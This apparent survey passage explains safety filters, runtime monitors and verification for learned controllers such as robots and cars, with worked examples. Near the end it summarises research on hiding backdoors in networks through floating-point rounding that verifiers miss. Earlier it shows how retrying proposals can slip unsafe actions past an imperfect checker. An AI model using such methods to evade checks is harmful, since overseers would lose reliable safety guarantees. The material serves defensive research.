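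A filter may also refuse safe actions because it lacks the information to tell them from unsafe ones. Robots with cameras often use a latent, a short list of numbers that a network computes from the image. If a safe action and an unsafe one fall into the same small cell of possible latents, a filter that makes one decision per cell must accept both or refuse both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) defines the overlap as the share of safe actions that fall in cells with unsafe ones, and proves that no filter of this type can refuse a smaller share of safe actions without accepting an unsafe action from the data.

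The study compared three latents for a safety filter on a robot planning task. Filters that used the planner's own latent, or one trained jointly for planning and safety, blocked many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most goals. With a latent from a separate safety network, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the filter still prevented most contacts. However, more runs ended in contact with a wall under this filter than under the other two.

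### Time lost in search, performance lost in control

A bad suggestion only wastes time in a proof search, because the program can discard it and try another, but a car can't undo a command it has carried out. When the car's network outputs a command to accelerate towards a wall, the filter has to send some command immediately. If that command brakes the car harder than necessary, later computation can't recover the lost progress.

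Algorithms that use predictions show the same difference. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Dinitz and colleagues, who start a program for matching problems from a predicted partial solution. The program takes longer when the prediction is poor, because it has to repair the predicted solution. In online problems, which require decisions before the facts are known, a poor prediction instead leads to worse decisions.

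The two kinds of loss can also occur together. The path planner described earlier accepts a route up to w times as long as the best one in exchange for fewer restrictions on the search. And if a robot must move within a tenth of a second, a slow search worsens its performance as well as taking time. A study of search should therefore report how many problems the program solves within a time limit, and a study of control should report how well the chosen actions perform.

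### Renting or buying skis

Ski rental is the standard example of an online problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how long the season will last. A skier who knew would buy on the first day if the season lasted ten days or more, and otherwise rent throughout. The ideal cost is therefore the number of days or 10, whichever is less.

Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for nine days and buy on day 10. If the season lasts nine days or less, the skier pays the ideal cost. If it lasts longer, the skier pays 9 + 10 = 19, or 1.9 times the ideal. Buying on any other day gives a higher worst-case ratio. For example, someone who buys on day 5 pays 14 in total. If the season ends that evening, this is 2.8 times the 5 that renting would have cost.

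Suppose a learned component forecasts the length of the season. The consistency of a rule that uses the forecast is its worst ratio of actual to ideal cost when the forecast is right, and its robustness is the worst ratio for any forecast, right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain a rule by Purohit and colleagues that has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. For a purchase price B, the skier buys on day λB if the forecast is at least B days, and on day B/λ otherwise, rounding up.

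With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 after a long forecast. If the forecast is right, the cost is 4 + 10 = 14, a ratio of 1.4. If the season ends on day 5, the ratio is 14/5 = 2.8. After a short forecast, the skier waits until day 20 to buy. A correct short forecast gives the ideal cost, but if the season lasts 20 days or more, the skier pays 19 + 10 = 29, a ratio of 2.9. With λ = 0.2, the purchase days are 2 and 50.

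| λ | Purchase day, long forecast | Purchase day, short forecast | Ratio if a long forecast is right | Worst ratio if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 1.1 | 5.9 |

In general,

consistency ≤ 1 + λ and robustness ≤ 1 + 1/λ.

Buying early adds at most λB in rent to the price B, so the total is at most 1 + λ times the ideal cost B. Buying late adds at most B/λ in rent, so the limit is 1 + 1/λ. The same limit applies when the forecast is long and wrong. For intermediate cases, Zhao and colleagues also give a bound of 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) × ideal cost), where η is the forecast's error in days.

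The best λ depends on how accurate the forecasts are, so the bounds alone don't determine it. Compared with buying on day 10, buying on day 5 saves 5 when a long forecast is right and loses at most 9 when it is wrong. Buying on day 5 is therefore cheaper on average if more than 9 in 14 long forecasts (64%) are right, even if every wrong one loses the full 9.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the forecast puts no limit on the ratio of expected cost to ideal cost. Someone who completely trusts a forecast of a short season never buys, and pays 1,000 in a season of 1,000 days when the ideal cost is 10. Following the forecast only half the time still gives an expected ratio above 50, and the ratio grows with the length of the season. Randomness does help in choosing the purchase day. Without a forecast, the best random rule has an expected ratio of about 1.58.

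Deterministic rules cannot improve much on this trade-off. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) credits Wei and Zhang with the matching lower bounds. In the limit of a large purchase price, no deterministic rule can beat either 1 + λ or 1 + 1/λ without exceeding the other. At a small price such as 10, rounding lets the ratios fall slightly below these bounds, as they do in the table.

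However, those lower bounds concern the worst forecast, and Li and colleagues show that a rule can do better for particular forecasts. After a short forecast, buying on day 10 and buying on day 20 both give the ideal cost if the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, buying on day 10 limits the cost to 1.9 times the ideal instead of 2.9. The overall robustness barely improves, because the cost can still reach 2.8 times the ideal when a long forecast is wrong. Li and colleagues applied their improved rules to power management, where a computer decides whether to keep a device running or to shut it down and use energy restarting it later.

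### Control with untrusted predictions

A controller makes a new decision at every step and can learn from its earlier ones how far to trust a forecast. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, describes a controller that plans a few steps ahead with two forecasts of the disturbances it will meet. One comes from an untrusted learned model. The other is a fixed nominal forecast, often that there will be no disturbance at all. The controller plans for

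λ × learned forecast + (1 − λ) × nominal forecast,

so here a larger λ means more trust, the reverse of the ski rule. If the learned forecast is a gust of 3, the nominal one is 0 and λ is 0.8, the controller plans for a gust of 2.4. A few steps later it observes the true disturbances and adjusts λ in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Li proves that the controller's total cost is at most 1 + 2√ζ + ζ times that of an ideal controller that knows every disturbance in advance. The quantity ζ adds up the losses from planning only a few steps ahead, from learning λ and from forecast errors, and divides them by the ideal cost. Up to a constant factor, forecast errors contribute

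E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂),

where E₁ and E₂ are the total squared errors of the learned and the nominal forecast. If E₂ is 12, this term is 0 for a perfect learned forecast, 3 when E₁ is 4, and just under 12 when E₁ is a million. A very bad forecast therefore does little more harm than having none. In long runs the other two losses become negligible, provided that the ideal cost grows in proportion to the length of the run and the planning horizon grows slowly with it.

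For linear systems with quadratic costs, Li gives a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to constant factors under some further conditions. Li states the lower bound for every controller, but the proof covers only those that blend the two forecasts with a fixed weight. For nonlinear systems there is only an upper bound, so a better method may exist.

In one experiment, a simulated robot followed a looping path for 200 steps. The learned forecasts were perfect except in the middle third, when an attacker corrupted them in two of every five steps. A controller that always relied on the forecasts became unstable. Li's controller reduced λ to almost zero during the attack and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested.

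None of this makes the robot safe by itself, because the ratio only limits cost and does not prevent collisions. Li assumes a safe set in which any command that is safe for one permitted disturbance is safe for all of them. A real system would need something like a worst-case safety filter to meet that condition.

Operators can also decide in advance how much performance to give up. Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, consider a grid battery that wears out with use, so trading today reduces future revenue. A learned component estimates that future revenue. The operator chooses ε, and the algorithm guarantees revenue within a factor of 1 + ε of what following the estimate would have earned. With ε = 0.1, the operator earns at least 91% of that amount. Within this limit, the algorithm chooses the actions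 that best protect against a bad estimate.

### Measured overheads

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues made an early attempt to measure several of these overheads together. Their program searches for a simple formula that imitates a network's commands and for an invariant that proves the formula safe. The formula serves as the trusted controller in a Simplex arrangement. They tested 15 simulated systems, each in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Computing each filter took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes, and using it increased the running time by 2% to 21%.

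On seven of the systems, the network never failed and the filter never intervened, so the filter's only effect while running was to add computing time. The table shows five of the others. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle, so lower numbers are better.

| System | Variables | Failed runs, network alone | Interventions | Added running time | Steps, filtered network | Steps, formula alone |
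|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight cars in line | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The filter prevented all the failures, and the filtered network settled faster than the formula on every system. Evaluating the invariant at every step probably accounts for much of the oscillator's high overhead, since an invariant of the type Zhu and colleagues used can have over 7,000 terms in 18 variables. They attribute the overhead to the number of interventions, but the filter intervened in fewer than 2% of the steps.

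A more permissive invariant can also be slower to evaluate. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the invariant's degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by only 4% and increased the overhead from 7% to 27%. On the pendulum, the same change reduced interventions by 24% and added one percentage point of overhead. For the eight cars, the search found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

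These percentages do not apply to other filters. In the later work on verification-guided shielding, checking every decision made the agents several times slower.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning compare three ways of intervening: masking (used by pre-shields), replacement (substituting another safe action) and projection (used by minimal-change filters).

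*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that replacement and projection often take less computation than masking, because they need to find only one safe action rather than all of them. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which replacement, often the easiest method to implement, performed best, even though projection changes the agent's choice least.

One possible reason is that projection can hide information from the learning algorithm. If the car approaching the wall may accelerate at no more than 0.93 m/s², proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s² all produce the same command and reward, so the agent cannot tell that 1 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of each correction.

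Markgraf and colleagues tested the remedy on four simulated tasks. The table shows average results for one learning algorithm, without a penalty and with the largest penalty they tried. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Return, no penalty | Interventions, large penalty | Return, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 194.2 | −49.4 | 45.9 | −42.8 |
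| Pendulum | 0.01 | −11.5 | 0.0 | −45.5 |
| Building energy | 17.2 | −16.1 | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Navigation | 83.9 | −34.2 | 97.5 | −48.1 |

On the quadrotor, the penalty reduced interventions and improved returns, although results varied widely between runs. On the pendulum and in the building, interventions stopped but returns fell. In the navigation task, interventions increased and returns fell. The shortest safe route there passes close to obstacles, so the best commands lie at the edge of what the filter allows. The same filter was in place throughout, so avoiding interventions does not strengthen the safety guarantee and may lead the agent to give up useful actions.

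The learning algorithm can instead treat the projection as part of the network and calculate how each correction changes with the proposal. This works badly without a remedy for aliasing, because the calculated change can be zero. With a remedy, the best version matched or beat the penalty method on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

### When a guarantee improves performance

A guarantee can improve performance by allowing engineers to use the learned component at all. If the alternative is the fallback alone, the relevant comparison for the self-driving car above is 146 steps against 514.

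A safety filter need not reduce what an agent can eventually learn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that could take the system out of the largest safe set. Every safe way of behaving remains available because the filter passes safe actions unchanged, and every agent behaves safely once it acts through the filter. The best filtered agent therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe agent. The proof assumes that training starts inside the safe set and that the filter and the environment stay fixed. The filtered agent may still earn less than an agent that breaks the safety rule, and a filter that refuses safe actions can lower the return.

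Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot. One filter simulates the proposed action followed by braking, and passes the action only if the robot comes to a safe stop. With this filter, the robot committed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. When the task was to circle quickly inside a walled square, the filtered agent learned faster and ended with a higher return than the unfiltered one. When the task was only to reach a goal, the two agents' returns were about the same.

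The difference probably depends on how often seeking reward leads the agent into danger. Fast circling brings the robot close to the walls, and every crash ended the unfiltered agent's training episode, so the filter prevented a lot of wasted experience. The delivery drone's shortest route ran close to buildings, and it also learned faster with a shield that allowed a small risk. In the goal-reaching task, by contrast, many routes avoid the obstacles anyway. On a cart-pole, the filter in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* barely changed the return (88.6 with it and 88.5 without) but reduced the share of steps outside the safe set from 23% to zero.

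The agent has to train with the filter in place to get these benefits. *FAITH* (2026) tested leaving the filter out of the agent's training. Returns fell because the agent had not adapted to the corrections, and safety also fell slightly. The filter was learned from the agent's experience, and an agent that proposes more unsafe actions may make a good filter harder to learn.

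## Testing the specification, the model and the sensors

A filter relies on a specification and a model that people write, and on readings from sensors. No proof about the car can establish that these are correct. If any of them is wrong, the system can be unsafe even though its proof is valid.

### Proving the wrong statement

IronFleet is a formally verified distributed system in which several computers keep copies of the same data. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so the system has to recognise repeats. Otherwise a request to withdraw £100 might take £200. IronFleet's code handled repeats correctly, but its specification did not require this. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) recount in *DafnyCert* that when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that filters out repeats, the faulty version still passed verification.

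A hazard can also lie outside the verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified compression program with random inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software the program runs on.

Some specifications are so weak that an incorrect program can satisfy them. Silva and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. If the ladder's only rung is at a height of 463 and the largest permitted step is 1, the program correctly returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 would also pass verification.

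Language models make similar mistakes when they write specifications. In a case from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify that two numbers have no common factor. Its specification required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Experts can also get a specification wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification behind a verified cryptographic library. The report is one side of a public dispute with the library's developer, Cryspen, which had said that nobody had found bugs in the verified code.

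A simple way to test a specification is to give it wrong answers and see whether it rejects them. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) uses both wrong and correct answers, and notes that the test misses any requirement that none of the examples exercises.

Silva and colleagues look for proof that a specification is strong or weak. Their tool works with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It runs a program twice on the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that the results are equal. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one answer. If it fails, the tool makes small changes to the program and looks for a version that still passes verification but gives a different answer. The tool settled 91% of 3,910 programs from two benchmarks, and the researchers produced evidence for the rest by other means. In total, 3,323 of the specifications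 (85%) allowed more than one answer.

A specification can also allow exactly one answer, but the wrong one. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should remove the first element of a list. Its specification instead describes the list without its last element, so a program that removes the last element passes verification. The paper's method for finding such errors uses one language model to translate the specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second to compare the translation with the requirement. On Dafny programs, this method flagged 94.5% of the wrong specifications and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones. On theorems in Lean, it flagged 88.4% of the wrong ones. The method can direct a human reviewer to likely errors, but a specification that passes may still be wrong.

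A safety specification for a car deliberately allows many commands, so permitting more than one answer is not a fault. Engineers have to look instead for hazards the specification leaves out. In the example of the car approaching a wall, the specification requires only that the car never hit the wall, so it allows the filter to brake so hard that a lorry behind runs into the car.

### A car with weak brakes

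The filter for that car assumes that the brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can manage only 4 m/s². The car is 52 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the network proposes full acceleration, and the filter reduces this to 0.93 m/s². Half a second later, the car is 41.9 m from the wall at 20.5 m/s. The filter now commands full braking, but the car needs 52.4 m to stop on this road, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

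The proof is correct, but it assumes better brakes than the car has. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, a proof applies to a real system only as far as the model is adequate. The table shows the gap the filter should require at 20 m/s under each assumption.

| Command for the next half second | Gap if brakes reach 5 m/s² | Gap if brakes reach 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
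| Full acceleration (2 m/s²) | 54.35 m | 65.4 m |
| Coasting | 50 m | 60 m |
| Full braking | 40 m | 50 m |

With the cautious assumption, the filter would have made the car brake at about 3.2 m/s² or more from 52 m, and the car would have stopped in time. But the filter would also intervene earlier on dry roads. Designing for the worst road may be impractical, because the car needs 200 m to stop from the same speed on ice that allows only 1 m/s². Engineers can forbid driving on ice or have the car check its assumptions as it drives.

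### Comparing the model with what happens

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) derives monitors that test whether successive measurements fit the model used in the safety proof. For the car, the model predicts that half a second of full braking reduces the speed by 2.5 m/s. On the wet road, the speed falls by only 2 m/s, so a monitor with accurate sensors detects the mismatch at once.

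In this example the alarm comes too late. By then the car is 32 m from the wall at 18.5 m/s and needs 43 m to stop. At 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop, but the filter does not command braking harder than 4 m/s² until the gap is below 41.9 m. Earlier, gentler braking gives no warning, because the wet road can supply a commanded 2 m/s² and the measurements then fit the model.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback keeps the system safe if it replaces a rejected command before the car carries it out. They also prove that, when physical motion departs from the model, the fallback would keep the system safe if it acted from the moment the departure began. But a monitor can observe the departure only afterwards, so they also build expected errors into the proof. For instance, if wheel slip can change the acceleration by up to 1 m/s², the proof has to cover every actual acceleration within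 1 m/s² of the command.

A mismatch is much more useful if it is found early. Suppose the car brakes hard at a junction several minutes before it approaches the wall, and the monitor finds that it slows at only 4 m/s². The braking condition holds for every positive value of B, so the software can substitute 4 for 5 and continue with a valid filter. This works only if the car is already inside the new safe set, which at 20 m/s means it is at least 50 m from any obstacle. If it is closer, braking is still sensible, but the proof no longer guarantees that the car will stop in time.

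Designers should decide in advance how the system will respond when a monitor detects a violation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating, for each monitor, which assumption it tests, which signal it uses and how often, what counts as a violation, how the system must respond and by when, and who has the authority to resolve the problem. It also recommends watching for gradual changes. If the safety filter starts intervening more often, the safety margin may be shrinking even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

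### Telling a wrong model from bad luck

When the model contains probabilities, a single surprising event is weak evidence that the model is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. In the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves left with 0.55.

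Their monitor works like a gambler who bets against the model. It starts with 1 unit of money and stakes everything on each move. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. If the model is correct, the average multiplier is at most

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the gambler cannot expect to gain. A theorem about such fair bets implies that the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20 units, which limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, however long the run. With the real wind, an agent that always moves right would typically trigger the alarm after about 67 moves.

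In practice the right bet isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to learn it from observations. Kurečka and colleagues compared several designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chose left 90% of the time. A monitor given information about the wind in advance needed about 130 steps. One that learned separately for each cell and action needed about 2,100, because it could not use evidence from one cell in another. Their design, which uses the agent's coordinates and pools evidence across cells, needed about 350.

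In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) instead score how well the model predicted each outcome and track the average score. Their monitor can give more weight to the transitions that matter most for safety, and it can compare the model with a more conservative one that engineers already trust. A monitor of this type, adapted to the windy line, needed about 1,200 steps. It can also miss a mismatch entirely, for example when the agent moves left and right equally often, because the success rates of 0.95 and 0.55 then average 0.75, which is exactly the middle of the model's predicted range.

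Kurečka and colleagues also ran a general version of their monitor, without coordinates, on a large set of systems for up to 10,000 steps per run. Of the runs where a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm, theirs missed 5.0%, the score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%.

Even a good monitor tests the model only in situations that the system has met. If the car has never braked hard, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the model predicts hard braking correctly. Waiting for 67 observations may be acceptable for a slow drift in a warehouse robot's wheels, but not when one wrong prediction could cause a crash.

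### Learned models of the environment

The model itself may be learned from data. Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* presents VELM, a program that learns a formula for a system's motion. VELM surrounds each prediction with an error band wide enough to cover every observation so far. It then computes a region in which a simple controller stays safe for all errors within the band. A shield lets the neural network act only if every predicted next state lies in that region. If the system lands outside the band, VELM learns a new model.

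Wang and Zhu prove that if, from every state and for every action, the next state falls outside the band with probability less than δ, then the system is safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ = 0.001, this bound is 82% after 200 steps and 37% after 1,000, so a strong guarantee over a long run requires a very small δ.

Data alone cannot establish δ for every state. If 3,000 new, independent observations all fall within the band, testers can be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below 0.1% in situations like those sampled. The rate could still be much higher in rare situations, or in those the agent reaches only after learning to drive faster.

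In simulations of ten control tasks, VELM reduced unsafe steps by 99.7% compared with SPICE, an earlier method that also uses a learned model. Most of the remaining unsafe steps came from the first controller, which explores without a shield because there is no model yet.

A planner can make errors in a learned model more dangerous because it searches for actions with good predicted results. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that this search favours actions whose results the model overestimates. If a model predicts 999 of 1,000 routes correctly but wrongly predicts that the last is clear and shorter than the others, the planner will choose the last one.

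### Retrying until an unsafe proposal passes

Repeated proposals cause a similar problem for a checker that sometimes makes mistakes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a checker that applies a statistical test to each proposal and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. Suppose every available action is unsafe, and the learned component keeps proposing new ones until the checker accepts one. If the errors are independent, the probability that an unsafe proposal passes within k tries is

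1 − 0.95^k,

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The component does not have to be malicious, since many planners routinely try again after a rejection. Without independence, the probability after 10 tries can be anywhere from 5%, if the test makes the same error every time, to 50%, if no two errors ever coincide.

The remedy is for the checker to certify the whole set of allowed actions at once. It computes this set from its measurements, and its error rate α is the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The system carries out a proposal if it is in the set and otherwise uses the fallback. Retries do not increase α, because they do not change the set. The braking filter works like this when it calculates from one measurement that every acceleration up to 0.93 m/s² is allowed. If it took a new, noisy measurement for each proposal, retries would again increase the risk.

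Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is neither stronger nor weaker than needed for a single decision. Across all possible components, including one that has access to the true state and is designed to cause harm, the highest probability that the system carries out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. The probability cannot be higher because the system carries out only proposals in the set, and it cannot be lower because a component with access to the true state could propose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one.

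Over a run of T decisions, the theorem gives

probability of violating the specification ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where η is the probability that the proof made at design time, including the proof about the fallback, does not hold. At two decisions a second, an hour's drive has 7,200 decisions. If each α is one in a million, they contribute at most 0.72%. The bound stays the same if engineers retrain or replace the network, even in the middle of a drive. A worse network only makes the fallback act more often.

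The theorem has three assumptions:

- The component has no other route to the actuator, and nothing it says can enlarge the set. A rule that skips the check whenever the network reports high confidence would break this assumption.
- The design-time proof holds with probability at least 1 − η, whatever the component does.
- A technical condition ensures that the probabilities are well defined. It always holds if the number of actions is finite.

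An action is "unsafe" here if the design-time analysis does not count it as safe in the true state. If engineers assumed braking of 5 m/s² in that analysis and the road allows only 4, the car will hit the wall even if the checker certifies its set perfectly, because the second assumption is wrong. An action outside the approved list might also do no harm, so certifying the whole set is necessary for the guarantee about proposals but not for safety itself.

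### When two states look alike

A second theorem limits what any checker can do with poor measurements. Return to the car 52 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Coasting for half a second is safe on a dry road, where it requires 50 m, but not on the wet road, where it requires 60 m. Let α be the probability that the checker's set contains an unsafe action when the road is wet, and β the probability that the checker refuses coasting when the road is dry. Let δ now measure how well the sensors can distinguish the two roads, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

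α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts from the wet road, where the checker allows coasting with probability at most α. Switching to the dry road changes the probability of any decision by at most δ, so the checker allows coasting there with probability at most α + δ and therefore refuses with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

If the sensors cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones, a checker that errs on at most 1% of wet roads must refuse coasting on at least 99% of dry ones. If a friction sensor identifies 60% of dry roads and never classifies a wet road as dry, δ is 0.6, and the checker must still refuse coasting on at least 39% of dry roads.

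Safe driving is still possible. Designers can exclude wet roads, for example by keeping the car in its garage when it rains. Alternatively, the checker can allow only commands that are safe on both wet and dry roads, such as braking at 3.2 m/s² or more. If no proposed command is safe on both, the fallback must take over, and its proof must cover both. A better sensor reduces how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

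### Putting limits on measurement errors

The same idea applies to ordinary sensor errors. The checker computes a set of possible states and allows only actions that are safe in all of them, as the drone's shield does when the drone's position is uncertain. Suppose the measured gap may be wrong by 2 m and the measured speed by 0.5 m/s. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, the car might be travelling at 20.5 m/s, and full acceleration would then require a gap of 56.7 m. Adding 2 m for the error in the gap raises the required measured gap to 58.7 m, instead of 54.35 m.

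If the checker calculates the allowed actions from this set by a fixed rule, without testing samples, that step adds no statistical risk. The probability of a violation is then at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves the computed set during the drive.

Γ is easy to underestimate. If each measurement has its own 95% error limits and the errors are independent, all the limits hold together only 90% of the time for two measurements and 51% of the time for 13. The chance of a failure also grows over time. With two decisions a second and independent errors, limits that hold 95% of the time at each decision are more likely than not to fail at least once within seven seconds. Engineers therefore need limits that hold for all measurements together and throughout the drive.

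Conformal prediction is a popular way to set such limits. Engineers measure errors in a calibration sample and choose a margin that would cover, say, 95% of new ones. The method makes few assumptions about the sensor, but new data must resemble the calibration data. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, point out that deployment routinely breaks this condition, for instance in a new building or different light. Wan and colleagues add that limits calibrated with one controller need not hold with another, because a new controller can take the system into different situations. That would undo the main benefit of their theorem, that engineers can replace the network freely.

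A good average can hide errors where they matter most. For example, a distance sensor that is accurate in 95% of all readings might fail in every reading near a glass wall.

### When the controller and the checker share a sensor

Suppose the car's depth sensor fails to detect a glass wall and measures the distance to something beyond it. The network accelerates because the road appears clear, and the filter allows this because the measured gap is 200 m. Both calculations are correct for that reading.

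Sharing a sensor can therefore remove most of the benefit of a checker. If the network and the filter each fail once in 1,000 approaches, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million approaches. But if the shared sensor misses the obstacle once in 10,000 approaches, they fail together at least 100 times as often.

Zhong and colleagues say that their robot design does not cover some hazards, including transparent obstacles and heavy loads that lengthen the stopping distance. The design uses a learned model to rank possible actions and a fixed shield to reject unsafe ones. The learned model cannot override the shield. In 600 simulated runs of each version, the robot collided in 18% of runs without either part, in 4% with the shield alone and in 3% with both. The shield enforced its rules throughout, so the remaining collisions must have come from gaps in the shield's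 model, measurements or fallback.

Shared training can cause the same problem as a shared sensor. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that when one learned model both chooses actions and evaluates them, errors in its data or internal representation affect both jobs. A robot that has lost track of a hidden obstacle may predict a clear path, choose it and rate it as safe. Testing a controller in a simulator trained on the same recordings has the same weakness.

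Giving the checker its own sensor helps most if the two sensors fail for different reasons. A second camera of the same type would miss the glass too, but an ultrasonic sensor would probably detect it at short range. The filter can use the smaller of the two measured gaps, and a large disagreement can trigger the fallback. But the ultrasonic sensor must detect the wall early enough for the car to stop. If its range is 5 m, the car can rely on it only at speeds up to about 5 m/s, even with brakes that slow the car at 5 m/s² and a filter that checks every half second.

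A model monitor can catch some sensor faults without a second sensor. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a fixed wall should measure a gap that shrinks by 10 m every half second, so a reading that stays at 80 m reveals a frozen sensor. The monitor would miss a glass wall that the sensor can't detect, because the readings would fit a clear road until the collision.

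## Making sure the checker can be trusted

The braking condition in the earlier examples is a formula, but the car runs a program that evaluates it. Suppose a programmer stores the speed in tenths of a metre per second and its square in a signed 16-bit number, whose maximum is 32,767. At 20 m/s the speed is stored as 200 and its square is 40,000, which typically wraps round to −25,536. The program then calculates a stopping distance of −25.5 m instead of 40 m and lets the car coast into the wall. The proof in KeYmaera X is still valid, because it is about the formula.

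*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) mentions a type-conversion error that destroyed a rocket worth $370 million. Even if the program is right, its arithmetic may differ from the arithmetic assumed in the proof, the compiler may mistranslate it, or the processor may fail. The verifiers and proof checkers that engineers rely on are also programs, so they can fail in the same ways.

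### When rounding breaks a proof

Most networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^24 = 16,777,216 these numbers are 2 apart, so 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216. Consider a unit in a network that adds three numbers from left to right:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

The exact answer is 1, so a proof over real numbers can establish that the output is at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic the output is 0, so the deployed network violates the property. The output is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and also in 32-bit arithmetic if the software does the subtraction first.

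Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used units like this to hide backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was sensitive to the order of the additions, which can depend on the hardware and on how many images the software processes at once. In one setup with a graphics processor, it labelled 0.11% of images correctly when processing them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

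Szász and colleagues then tried eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them missed the backdoor that depended on precision. They all caught the easiest of three order-dependent backdoors and missed the hardest, although the hardest never activated in the eight environments tested. Most of these tools allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the output the network would have in exact real-number arithmetic, which is not how networks are run in practice.

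These networks were sabotaged, but rounding also affects ordinary ones. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but Manino and colleagues give a case where its 32-bit version does. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at about x = 15.0000029. At the second input, adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where floating-point numbers are twice as far apart, and rounding makes it slightly too large.

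An error that small matters only if the proof leaves no room for it. By a standard estimate, adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, causes an error of at most about

(n − 1) × 2^(−24) × (the sum of their absolute values).

For 100 numbers between −1 and 1, this allowance is 0.0006. For the backdoor unit it is about 4, so a verifier that added it could not prove that the output is at least 0.5. The verifier also has to carry the allowance through the later layers, which may magnify it. Szász and colleagues suggest analysing one fixed precision and order of operations, which works only if the deployed system uses the same precision and order. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound.

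Analysing the network's code directly would cover its arithmetic, but the tools for this are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs and the wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong.

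### How a competition detects wrong answers

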